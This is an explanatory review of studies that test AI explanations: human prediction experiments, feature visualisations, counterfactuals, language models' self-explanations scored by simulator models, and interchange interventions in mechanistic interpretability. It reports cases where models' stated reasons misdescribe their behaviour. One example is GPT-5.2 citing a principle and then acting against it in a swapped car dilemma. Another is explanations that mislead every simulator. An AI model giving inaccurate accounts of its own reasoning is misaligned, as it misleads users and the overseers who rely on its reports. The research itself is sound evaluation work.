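One of Hase and Bansal's networks sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and got 81 per cent of them right. Anyone who can tell a positive review from a negative one would predict this network's answers correctly about 81 per cent of the time without knowing anything about it. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose test reviews so that the network got only half of them right. But people's scores on those reviews don't show how well they would predict the network on ordinary ones.

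People can also learn a lot about a model by seeing what it does with a few examples, so a test needs a comparison in which people see the same examples without explanations. According to Hase and Bansal, no earlier simulation test had included one.

The explanation must not give away the answer. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) imagine a method that conveys only the model's prediction. Such a method might put a green border round every application the model approves. People would then score perfectly without learning how the model decides. To prevent this in a forward test, researchers explain some cases and ask about others. In a counterfactual test, they explain the original case and ask about the edited one.

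Hase and Bansal tested the same people before and after they saw explanations, a design that *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has since applied to language models. Colin and colleagues object that people may do better the second time because they have had practice. They put different people in each condition and gave one group a useless explanation, a heat map of what would catch a person's eye in a picture, regardless of how the model used the picture. If that group improved too, the real explanations might be working only by making people pay more attention.

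### Five methods and 32 students

Hase and Bansal tested 32 students on the film reviews and on a network that predicts from personal details whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one case.
- Anchor finds a rule that nearly always gives the same output when it applies.
- The prototype method shows a similar example that the model has learned from.
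- The decision boundary method shows a series of edits that changes the output, so it is a kind of counterfactual explanation.
- The composite method combines the other four.

Before seeing any explanations, the students predicted the model correctly 63 per cent of the time for reviews and 71 per cent for incomes. The explanations changed these scores by the following number of percentage points, with forward and counterfactual tests combined:

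| Method | Film reviews | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 |

The margins of error are about 9 to 13 points, so only LIME's effect in the income task is clearly above zero. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test, prototypes improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points, and no other effect was clear. That makes two clear effects in twenty comparisons, and we would expect about one by chance. But several of the changes are close to zero, which suggests that practice alone didn't help the students much.

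One of the failures shows what was missing from the explanations. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the students had to say what it would make of "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". It rated this as negative, but only 7 of 13 answers were correct. Anchor had explained the first rating by the word "bittersweet", which no longer appeared in the edited review, so its rule didn't apply. LIME gave the changed words so little weight that a reader would have expected the rating to stay the same. Both explanations may have described the original review well enough, but neither helped with this change. (The edited sentence is also unlike anything a reviewer would write, as Hase and Bansal admit.)

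### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues ran a larger forward test. They recruited 1,150 people online, and about 240 in each of three tasks passed their checks. Participants studied five pictures with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones. They did this three times. They could look back at the training pictures during the test, because Hase and Bansal's students had found it hard to remember what they had learned.

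In the first task, the network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second it sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. In the third it often confused two species of fox. All six methods that Colin and colleagues compared produce heat maps of the parts of a picture that mattered most to the output. The average scores for some of the groups, in per cent, were:

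| Explanation | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Useless heat map | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Grad-CAM | 82 | 83 | 54 |
| Saliency | 66 | 85 | 60 |
| SmoothGrad | 74 | 85 | 56 |

Grad-CAM was the most helpful method on the wolf task. Saliency was one of the worst on that task but among the best on the leaf task. No method helped on the fox task. Colin and colleagues say that the useless maps made people's predictions worse, but this happened on only two of the three tasks.

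The success with wolves is compatible with what Bilodeau and colleagues proved about feature attribution. Their theorem concerns small changes to a single case, judged by someone who has only the attribution for that case. These participants saw fifteen pictures together with the network's predictions. If the maps kept highlighting the snow, people could infer a general rule about snow and apply it to new pictures.

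Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps failed on the foxes because they show *where* to look but not *what* to look for. A map that highlights a fox's ear doesn't show whether the ear's shape or its width made the difference. In support, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two kinds of picture looked more alike. This explanation is plausible, but with only three tasks it is hard to rule out that other differences between the tasks caused the result.

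They also checked whether a common automatic test could have predicted these results. The test deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how far the network's score falls. Maps that did well on this test did not help people more, and may have helped them slightly less. So an explanation can pick out pixels that matter to the network without being much use to a person.

### Covering part of a picture

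People can also try to predict what happens inside a network. The networks in these picture experiments contain units that respond strongly to some images and weakly to others. To find out what a unit responds to, researchers often use feature visualisation. A computer starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the unit respond more strongly. The result might look like a dog's eye. Many researchers believed that such images show what causes the response, while photographs can mislead. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two the unit responds to.

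Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this belief with an intervention in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch reduced the unit's response as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that would activate the unit more. Most had nine reference images to help them, and the type of image depended on their group.

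Each group had 50 online participants, who each judged 18 pairs of pictures. The first two authors of the paper also took the test under every condition. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Reference images | Online participants | The two authors |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 67 | 69 |
| Photographs that activate the unit | 67 | 73 |
| A mixture of both | 67 | 68 |
| Photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66 | 70 |
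| None | 60 | 62 |

The paper's abstract gives 68 per cent for feature visualisations. The margins of error are 3 to 5 points, so feature visualisations helped a little, but there is no evidence that they helped more than ordinary photographs.

This experiment also shows why the group without explanations matters. Guessing at random gives 50 per cent, so without that group the visualisations would have seemed to add 17 points instead of 7. People can do fairly well without the visualisations, since someone who always chose the copy that left the main object uncovered would score 63 per cent.

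The authors scored only slightly higher than the participants, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores. Some units were much easier than others, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black. People also tended to do better when the two patches had very different effects. The patches were all the same size and shape, so they couldn't always cover exactly what the unit responded to, and better-fitting patches might have made the visualisations more useful.

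Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel later collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). Participants chose which of two photographs activated a unit more strongly. With photographs as references, they chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time, and feature visualisations helped them less in every network. Networks that were larger or trained on more pictures were no easier to interpret. None of the others was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was nearly ten years old.

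The scores of 80 and 67 per cent cannot be compared directly because they come from different tasks. The 80 per cent score came from pairs containing the photographs that activated the unit most and least, and people did far worse when the difference in activation was smaller. Two whole photographs also differ in many ways, so someone who thought that a unit responded to dogs' faces could pick the right photograph even if it actually responded to their eyes. The patches can expose that mistake by covering the eyes and leaving the rest of the face visible.

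### Learning from counterfactual explanations

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, had 100 people play a game feeding imaginary aliens. The players chose how much of each of five plants to use, and a model determined how fast the aliens multiplied. One plant helped only if the players also chose the right amount of at least one of two others, which they had to discover themselves. After every two choices, they saw what would have worked better. This is close to counterfactual simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim described it, since the players had to find a change that would improve the output.

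One group saw the smallest change in diet that would have improved the result. The other saw only diets that appeared in the model's training data. Kuhl and colleagues expected these diets to teach people more because they were more realistic, but the players learned more from the smallest changes. Perhaps this is because a small change contains fewer irrelevant differences, so it is easier to see which plant mattered.

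Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tested whether people learn more when they can control the explanations, in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026). They gave 64 students in Karlsruhe half an hour to study a model with five features, called A to E so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. Only A, B and C affected the output. Everyone could ask for as many counterfactual explanations as they liked. One group could use sliders to choose which features the explanations were more likely to change, a second group had sliders that moved at random, and a third had fixed settings.

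The students then said which features mattered, predicted the output for new cases and chose the change most likely to reverse an output. They averaged 7.7 out of 10 with fixed settings, 7.7 with random settings and 7.4 when they controlled the settings, and the differences were not significant. Students who controlled the settings explored far more than those with fixed settings and were the most frustrated of the three groups.

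This doesn't support the idea that interactive explanations teach people more when everyone has access to similar information. But with about 21 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a point. Kölmel and colleagues also think the model may have been too simple for control to make much difference. Every group saw counterfactual explanations, so the results don't show how much the students would have learned without any.

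### How well people think they understand

Asking people whether an explanation helped them is much easier than testing their predictions. Hase and Bansal also asked the students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did". Higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Ratings may therefore be slightly informative, but not enough to replace the prediction test. The students rated the composite explanations among the highest, but there is no clear evidence that these explanations helped them predict the model.

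In the alien game, the two groups learned different amounts but gave similar answers when Kuhl and colleagues asked them about the explanations. In Karlsruhe, by contrast, the three groups did about equally well on the test, but the students with fixed settings rated their own understanding at 4.3 out of 7, while those with control rated theirs at 3.1.

Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the students with fixed settings may have had an illusion of explanatory depth, like Rozenblit and Keil's participants who overestimated how well they understood zips. They report that Michael Chromik and Andreas Butz found this illusion in laypeople who read explanations of AI systems, and that seeing less information about the system can make the illusion worse.

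The Karlsruhe results fit this suggestion but don't strongly support it. The students with fixed settings did no worse on the test than those with sliders, so they may have judged themselves accurately while those with sliders underestimated themselves. The students also rated the statement "I understand how the application's algorithm works", and those with sliders might have been thinking of the program that produced the explanations, which was more complicated for them. To show that people overestimate their understanding of a model, we would need to ask them how many predictions they expect to get right and then count how many they do.

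### Following the steps without understanding

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, object that someone can watch a transparent process and reproduce it without understanding it. They compare this to the Chinese Room, John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rule book. They also distinguish functional from structural mental models. Someone with a functional model of a light switch knows that flipping it turns on the bulb, while someone with a structural model knows that flipping it closes an electrical circuit and can apply that knowledge to other circuits.

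People may be able to predict a model's decisions without understanding the model. Suppose a bank clerk has a flow chart of a loan model with hundreds of branches. He can follow it to the correct decision about any applicant, but he may have no idea which rejected applicants would be approved if their pay rose. If we let him keep the chart and ask about one applicant at a time, he will get full marks, and so would someone with a complete lookup table.

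This is less of a problem for the experiments described here. People who are right 67 or even 82 per cent of the time aren't reproducing the network's steps, and in Hase and Bansal's forward tests they couldn't look back at the explanations. But taking away the clerk's chart isn't always enough, because he could memorise it. It would be better to ask him something he can't answer by following the chart once.

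For the invented loan model, we could ask which applicants would get the same decision with or without a missed payment. Someone who only follows the steps would have to try one applicant after another, but someone who understands the rule can see that the answer is anyone who earns less than £40,000, whom the model refuses either way, or at least £60,000, whom it approves either way. This is close to de Regt and Dieks's idea of seeing what a theory implies without calculating. A time limit would make it harder to answer by calculation alone. Sokol and Flach similarly suggest testing people with a series of questions, as a teacher might.

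Even these questions test only a functional model. A person could answer all of them without knowing whether the program has a separate check for an income of £60,000. An applicant doesn't need to know this, but an engineer who is about to switch off one of the checks does. Correct predictions about applicants, however many she made, would not show that she knew it.

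## Testing what language models say about themselves

A language model can explain its decisions in words. If a bank used one to decide on loans, the model might refuse an applicant and explain that she earned too little for someone with a missed payment. A heat map comes from a separate method that researchers apply to a network, but this explanation comes from the same model as the decision, and anyone can read it. However, language models learn from human writing, which includes many sensible reasons for refusing loans. The model could produce one of these reasons even if it played no part in the refusal.

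Researchers check such explanations with a version of counterfactual simulation, often using a second language model as the simulator:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers change the question, for example by giving the applicant a higher income.
3. The simulator sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and predicts how the model will answer the changed question.
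4. The simulator predicts again, this time with the explanation as well.
5. The model answers the changed question, and the researchers see which predictions were right.

They repeat this with many questions. If A₀ is the simulator's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them, then

gain = A₁ − A₀,

normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

Suppose the simulator's accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent. It has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, so the normalised gain is 30 per cent. A simulator that goes from 90 to 93 per cent has the same normalised gain, although it gained only 3 points. If explanations make the predictions worse, the gain and the normalised gain are both negative. The normalised gain becomes unreliable when A₀ is very high, because one extra point is half of the possible improvement for a simulator that starts at 98 per cent.

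### Precision and generality

Yanda Chen and colleagues introduced this way of testing language models' explanations in 2023, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. In their example, a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer that penguins can fly. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader.

Chen and colleagues proposed two measures of a model's explanations. Precision is how often the model's answers to changed versions of a question match what a reader infers from the explanation, counting only the questions for which the reader can infer an answer. Generality is how varied those questions are. "All birds can fly" has implications for sparrows, ostriches and penguins, so it is more general than "eagles have strong wings". The two measures resemble Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's proposal to measure understanding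 by the range and accuracy of what-if answers. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations had low precision, and that the explanations people found more plausible were not more precise.

Neither measure compares the simulator's predictions with predictions made without explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds this comparison. It also repeats an example from Chen and colleagues of a changed question that doesn't test the explanation. A model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and explains that a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. To predict whether the model would also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the simulator needs the weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention.

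### People and models as simulators

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* used both people and models as simulators. In one example, GPT-4 answered that you couldn't replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. It explained that the two have different shapes, weights and purposes, and that the game would probably damage the Oscars. The simulators then had to predict GPT-4's answer if someone modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. A reader might expect a yes, because the shapes and weights no longer differ, or a no, because the balls would still damage the Oscars.

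Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to changed questions of seven kinds. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 per cent without GPT-4's explanations to 63.4 per cent with them, about 5 per cent of the possible improvement. With 100 questions of each kind, a change of two points could easily be due to chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of an explanation. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and was wrong.

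The model simulators seemed to benefit far more. GPT-3.5 gained about 30 points on average and GPT-4.1 about 15. However, these simulators could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas the volunteers always had to choose yes or no. When GPT-3.5 predicted GPT-4's answers to one set of changed questions, GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning had these effects:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
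|---|---|---|
| Questions on which it guessed | 57% | 91% |
| Accuracy when it guessed | 84% | 88% |
| Accuracy counting refusals as wrong | 48% | 81% |

The explanations mainly made GPT-3.5 more likely to guess. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to answer, its accuracy would have risen from about 69 to 85 per cent, a gain of 16 points instead of 33. That is still a large gain, but the published gains for models and people are not directly comparable.

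### Eighteen models explaining themselves

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models released in 2025. They took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. In six of these, the model had to make a judgement from a short description, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to leave. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five language models served as simulators, and explanations improved their average accuracy for every model tested. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

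| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 31 |

The smallest models gave the least helpful explanations, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not reliably explain themselves better. No simulator could have reached a normalised gain of 100 per cent, because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that someone who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would reach 78 per cent. The actual gain for that model was 36 per cent, so its inconsistency doesn't account for most of the shortfall.

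Averages can hide bad failures. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it kept going and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to keep going, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would keep going again. The normalised gain was only 6 per cent for the moral dilemmas, compared with 43 per cent for predicting diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30 per cent on the dilemmas, which means its explanations made its behaviour harder to predict.

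Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in about 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The label may be too harsh for some of these explanations, since the definition also covers cases where all five simulators would have been wrong without them.

Without an explanation, the simulators also often predicted that the model would change its answer when it didn't. As a simulator, Qwen 3 32B made this mistake in 39 per cent of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 20 per cent. Perhaps almost any reasonable explanation would have had this effect, by reminding the simulator why the original answer made sense.

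### Does a model know itself better than others do?

To test this possibility, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family, such as Claude instead of GPT-5. If the simulators only needed a reasonable case for the answer, the replacement should have helped them just as much.

Explanations from other models worked nearly as well. For OpenAI's GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with other models' explanations. In all five families, a model's own explanations did better, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. So models do seem to have some advantage in explaining themselves, but other models' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

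One case shows where the advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed how recently she had joined, while Claude's mentioned her low pay, junior position, age and education. When the researchers increased her education and time at the company, the two models gave different predictions. All five simulators correctly predicted a model's new answer when given that model's own explanation, and got it wrong when given the other model's.

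Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found no such advantage on a different task. They trained Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on records of how one of the two had responded to changed prompts, then asked both to predict how that model would respond to further changes. The model trained on its own record did no better than the one trained on the other model's record. The two results are compatible, because the outside explainers in the first experiment knew only one of the model's answers, while the outside model in the second had seen many. A model's advantage may therefore consist of things an outsider could learn by seeing enough of its answers, though neither experiment shows this directly.

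### Reasons, reasoning and highlighted text

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared models' own explanations with feature attributions. The models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that the passages don't answer. An attribution method found the parts of the passage that most influenced a model's answer. A template then turned the result into text such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the sentences. In another version, a language model rewrote the result more fluently.

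For each of 1,204 original questions, the changed question was simply another question about the same passage. GPT-5 mini acted as the simulator and had to predict the model's exact answer. The gains, in percentage points, were:

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
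| Fluent rewriting of the attribution | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Reason given after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

A fluent explanation was much less useful than a plain sentence copied from the passage. The models' reasoning helped most, but some of the information in it was about the passage rather than the model. In one case, the changed question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The simulator first predicted that the model would give a date. The model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and with this the simulator correctly predicted that the model would not answer. The simulator could have found that fact by reading the passage more carefully.

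Hong and Roth also used one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised the simulator's accuracy by 24 points in predicting Llama's answers, and by an average of 18 points in predicting the other two models' answers. So about three-quarters of the benefit didn't depend on the reasoning coming from the model being predicted.

Mayne and colleagues found that, for the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for users gave larger gains than the reasoning that preceded them. The reasoning averaged 722 words, more than five times the length of the explanations, so the simulators may have had trouble finding the relevant parts.

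### Training models to explain themselves

If researchers can measure how much an explanation helps a simulator, they can also train models to produce more helpful ones. In 2026, Peter Hase (who ran the earlier tests with Bansal) and Christopher Potts trained a model to write reasoning that supports correct predictions about changed questions. In much of this kind of training, researchers add a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and check whether the reasoning reveals that the hint affected the answer. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Hase and Potts's method improved results by 35 points with planted hints but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

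Karvonen and colleagues therefore looked for unusual behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from people's real conversations with chatbots, and had another model pick out surprising responses and investigate them. In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B described a piece of code containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = (a random whole number from 0 to max − 1) + min.

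In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) gives a number from 2 to 9, when it gives one from 2 to 11. The names "max" and "min" apparently caused the mistake, since Gemma made it only once in 30 attempts after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

From such experiments, Karvonen and colleagues built a test with claims of the form "this change to the prompt would change this behaviour". They counted a claim as true if the change altered the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it altered it by 15 or less. They gave some simulators three tools that read a network's internal values and describe what those values seem to represent, but none of the tools helped. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour but rarely connected them. For one of the tools, only 0.6 per cent of the true claims came with an explicit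 statement that one caused the other. The simulators therefore had to guess the effect of a change largely from an association, much as someone would who knew only that low barometer readings and storms occur together.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained two models on the investigations. Training them to answer yes or no to claims about their own behaviour worked well, even for kinds of prompt they hadn't seen in training. Both became about as good at this as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read their conversations. Training them to write full explanations gave mixed results. The explanations helped weak simulators predict the models' behaviour but misled strong ones, because they made specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

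The same explanations can have opposite effects on two simulators. Suppose a model's explanations point to the right prediction 65 per cent of the time, and both simulators always follow them. A simulator that would have been right 55 per cent of the time without them gains 10 percentage points, while one that would have been right 80 per cent of the time loses 15. The stronger simulator would do better to follow an explanation only when it has no good grounds for its own prediction, but this is harder when the explanations are written confidently.

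Strong simulators also gained less in the tests by Mayne and colleagues. Qwen 3 32B's accuracy rose from 65.0 to 76.9 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 79.4 to 84.2 per cent. Gemini had less room to improve, but it also achieved a smaller share of its possible improvement, 23 per cent compared with Qwen's 34 per cent. A gain measured with one simulator therefore may not hold for a better one.

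### Simulators that bypass the explanation

A simulator can also make good predictions without using the explanation. It can do the task itself and assume that the program will get it right, as with Hase and Bansal's film reviews.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found evidence that language models often take this shortcut. They tested explanations of programs that classify text, including one that sorts short biographies by profession. Like Hase and Bansal, they chose test texts so that the program classified half of them correctly, which meant a simulator that always gave the correct answer would score 50 per cent. Yet on several datasets, simulators given only the task and the names of the classes scored above 70 per cent, which required matching at least 40 per cent of the program's mistakes. The simulators had seen none of the program's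 predictions, so presumably the same texts were hard for both.

Adding explanations changed few of the predictions, and the content of the explanations seemed to matter surprisingly little. One method associated dentists with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave only words such as "professor" and "faculty", as signs that someone was *not* a dentist. The simulator's average score on three medical professions was 71.2 per cent with either method. Telling simulators to imitate the program generally lowered their scores.

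One remedy is to hide the names of the classes, so that the simulator has to predict "Class 1" instead of "dentist". But then an explanation can score well by revealing the hidden names. Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that did only this, and it beat all the real methods.

Three of the four simulators in the study showed small gains from explanations, which helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. The study therefore doesn't claim that simulators never use explanations. It didn't test models' explanations of themselves, so we can only infer what its findings mean for the other studies.

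The findings cast the most doubt on scores that lack a comparison, such as Chen and colleagues' precision. If a simulator with an explanation is right 80 per cent of the time, it might have been right just as often without it. The gain in accuracy from adding the explanation is a more reliable measure, because the simulator's own ability raises both scores. But the gain can still be too low if the simulator ignores a good explanation, or too high if the explanation merely helps it with the task, as the reasoning about the Office of Western Medicine did.

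The results of Mayne and colleagues hold up fairly well. The models they tested were right less than 60 per cent of the time on the tasks that had correct answers, so simulators couldn't have predicted them well just by solving the tasks. The simulators could still have made the same mistakes as the models, but this would mostly have raised the score they got without explanations. The comparison with other models' explanations is also a good check on whether explanations just help simulators with the task. It suggests that the small advantage of a model's own explanations is real, and that we should be much more cautious about the rest of the gain from explanations.

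### Whose understanding?

When a person predicts a model's behavior better after reading an explanation, this is some evidence that she understands the model better. When the simulator is another model, better predictions show that the explanation contains something that particular simulator can use. De Regt's point that a theory's intelligibility depends on its users' skills applies here. A language model can quickly read 700 words of reasoning about every loan decision, while an applicant may stop reading after the first paragraph.

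The evidence so far suggests that models are poor substitutes for people. In the study with volunteers, the model simulators made the same yes-or-no predictions as the people only about 60 per cent of the time, and random guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement. So a large gain for GPT-5 mini is little reason to expect that a loan applicant would benefit. But if a bank plans to have one language model check the decisions of another, the checking model is the right simulator to test.

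A gain also isn't strong evidence that the model giving the explanation understands itself, because an outsider's explanation produces most of the same gain, and we wouldn't credit the outsider with self-knowledge. The small advantage of the model's own explanation is better evidence, although it could arise because the model's explanations and answers come from the same tendencies.

### Choosing the changed questions

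Suppose the bank's language model follows the same rule as the invented loan model, and truthfully tells the applicant with a clean record that she needed an income of £40,000. A simulator takes this to be the rule for everyone. It will then be right on every changed question that alters only her income, and wrong on every one that gives her a missed payment and an income between £40,000 and £59,000. A researcher could therefore give the same explanation any score from 0 to 100 per cent by changing the mix of questions.

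The choice made a large difference in the study with volunteers. Before seeing any explanations, people correctly predicted GPT-4's answers 82 per cent of the time when the new question changed a word such as "all" or "some". When it reversed an assumption of the old one, as with the modified Oscars, they were right only 36 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. Explanations changed their accuracy by anywhere from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6, depending on the kind of change.

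Mayne and colleagues tried to make the choice less arbitrary by using real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Using real records avoids impossible cases. An earlier method, for example, produced a woman in her thirties who had gone through the menopause after the age of 40. The two-feature limit keeps the questions close enough to the original for the explanation to be relevant, and the normalised gain fell when more features were allowed to differ. But real records can miss the cases that expose a bad explanation. The bank's past applicants, for example, did not reveal that its network used postcodes while the surrogate used income.

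Karvonen and colleagues removed cases where a small edit to a prompt, such as changing a character's name from Sarah to Anna, altered the response for no apparent reason. They didn't expect anyone to be able to predict such cases. Removing them makes the test fairer to explanations, but it also means that a high score applies only to behaviour with a fairly clear cause.

The right questions also depend on who is asking. A regulator who suspects discrimination needs to know whether explanations remain accurate when only the postcode changes, and may reasonably reject an explanation that an applicant found useful.

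## Testing accounts of a network's inner workings by changing them

A regulator can check whether a model treats two postcodes differently without looking inside it, but an engineer who wants to switch off part of the model has to know how it works. The invented loan model, for instance, might calculate the income an applicant needs and compare it with her actual income, or it might make two separate checks. Both versions make the same decision in every case, so being able to predict the decisions doesn't tell the engineer which one the bank uses.

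Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to identify the algorithm, or series of steps, that a network runs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that researchers usually break the network into parts, propose what each part does and check the proposal against the network. If the proposal fails, they revise it and check again.

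A claim about a program's steps can be checked because it implies predictions about what would happen if somebody changed one of them. Suppose the bank's program works out the required income first. An applicant earns £45,000 and has a clean record, and her required income is £40,000, so the program approves her. If the engineer replaces the £40,000 with £60,000, the program should refuse her, even though her record is still clean. A version that doesn't work out the required income has no such value to replace. Of the three kinds of change that what-if questions can be about, only changes to internal values test the claim this directly.

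### Swapping in a value from another input

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a way of running such tests on neural networks. Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers. Somebody claims that it adds the first two and then adds the third to the result, and that a particular group of units holds the first sum. We can test this as follows:

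1. Run the network on 4, 5, 6 and record the values of those units. If the claim is right, they represent 9.
2. Run the network on 1, 2, 3, but replace the values of those units with the recorded ones.
3. Let the rest of the network finish the calculation.
4. Compare the output with the prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12. Without the change, the output would have been 6.

This is an interchange intervention, or a swap for short. An output of 12 supports the claim, but it doesn't rule out all the alternatives. Suppose the units actually hold the sum of the second and third numbers. On 4, 5, 6 this is 11, and the network would add it to the 1 from the other input, which also gives 12. Taking the value from 4, 5, 9 instead would separate the two claims:

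| What the units hold | Output with the value from 4, 5, 6 | Output with the value from 4, 5, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 12 | 12 |
| Sum of the last two numbers | 12 | 15 |
| Sum of all three numbers | 15 | 18 |

So a single swap is weak evidence, and the choice of swaps matters as much as the choice of questions does when we test a person. If each number is a whole number from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of them. The claim is that, for every pair,

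N(b, s) = A(b, s),

where N(b, s) is the network's output on input b after we insert the value from input s, and A(b, s) is what the algorithm gives after the same change to its first sum. If this always holds, and a similar test succeeds for the units that hold the third number, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In general, a causal abstraction is a simpler model whose variables each correspond to a separate group of the network's internal values, so that changing a variable in the model has the same effect as changing the matching values in the network. It can leave out most of the network's connections and still get the effects of these changes right.

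Before this method became common, researchers often used probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's internal values. A probe can find information that the network never uses. Geiger and colleagues compared the two methods on a language network. Probes found a certain piece of information in nearly every location tested, but swapping values showed that only a few of those locations affected the output in the expected way.

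### Scoring an account that is only partly right

Few real networks follow a simple algorithm perfectly, so researchers need a score for accounts that are nearly right. The usual one is interchange intervention accuracy, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses to measure how closely an algorithm fits a network:

accuracy = (swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's) / (all swaps tried).

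If the outputs match after 930 swaps out of 1,000, the accuracy is 93 per cent. But this figure can be misleading if most of the swaps shouldn't change anything. In the loan program, changing the required income affects the decision only if the applicant earns at least £40,000 but less than £60,000. If only 5 swaps in 100 should change the decision, an engineer who has picked out a value that the program ignores will still score 95 per cent. To avoid this, researchers can report accuracy separately for the swaps that should change the output.

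Geiger and colleagues measured partial success in another way. They trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using sentences with several words such as "every", "some" and "not". BERT, a language network, got 88 per cent of the test examples right, and an older kind of network got 46 per cent. They thought BERT might be comparing matching phrases in the two sentences and combining the results. To test this account, they took 1,000 examples and looked for the largest group within which every swap worked as it predicts. The groups were much larger for BERT than for the other network, but they didn't include all the examples. BERT therefore seems to work this way on some sentences but not on others.

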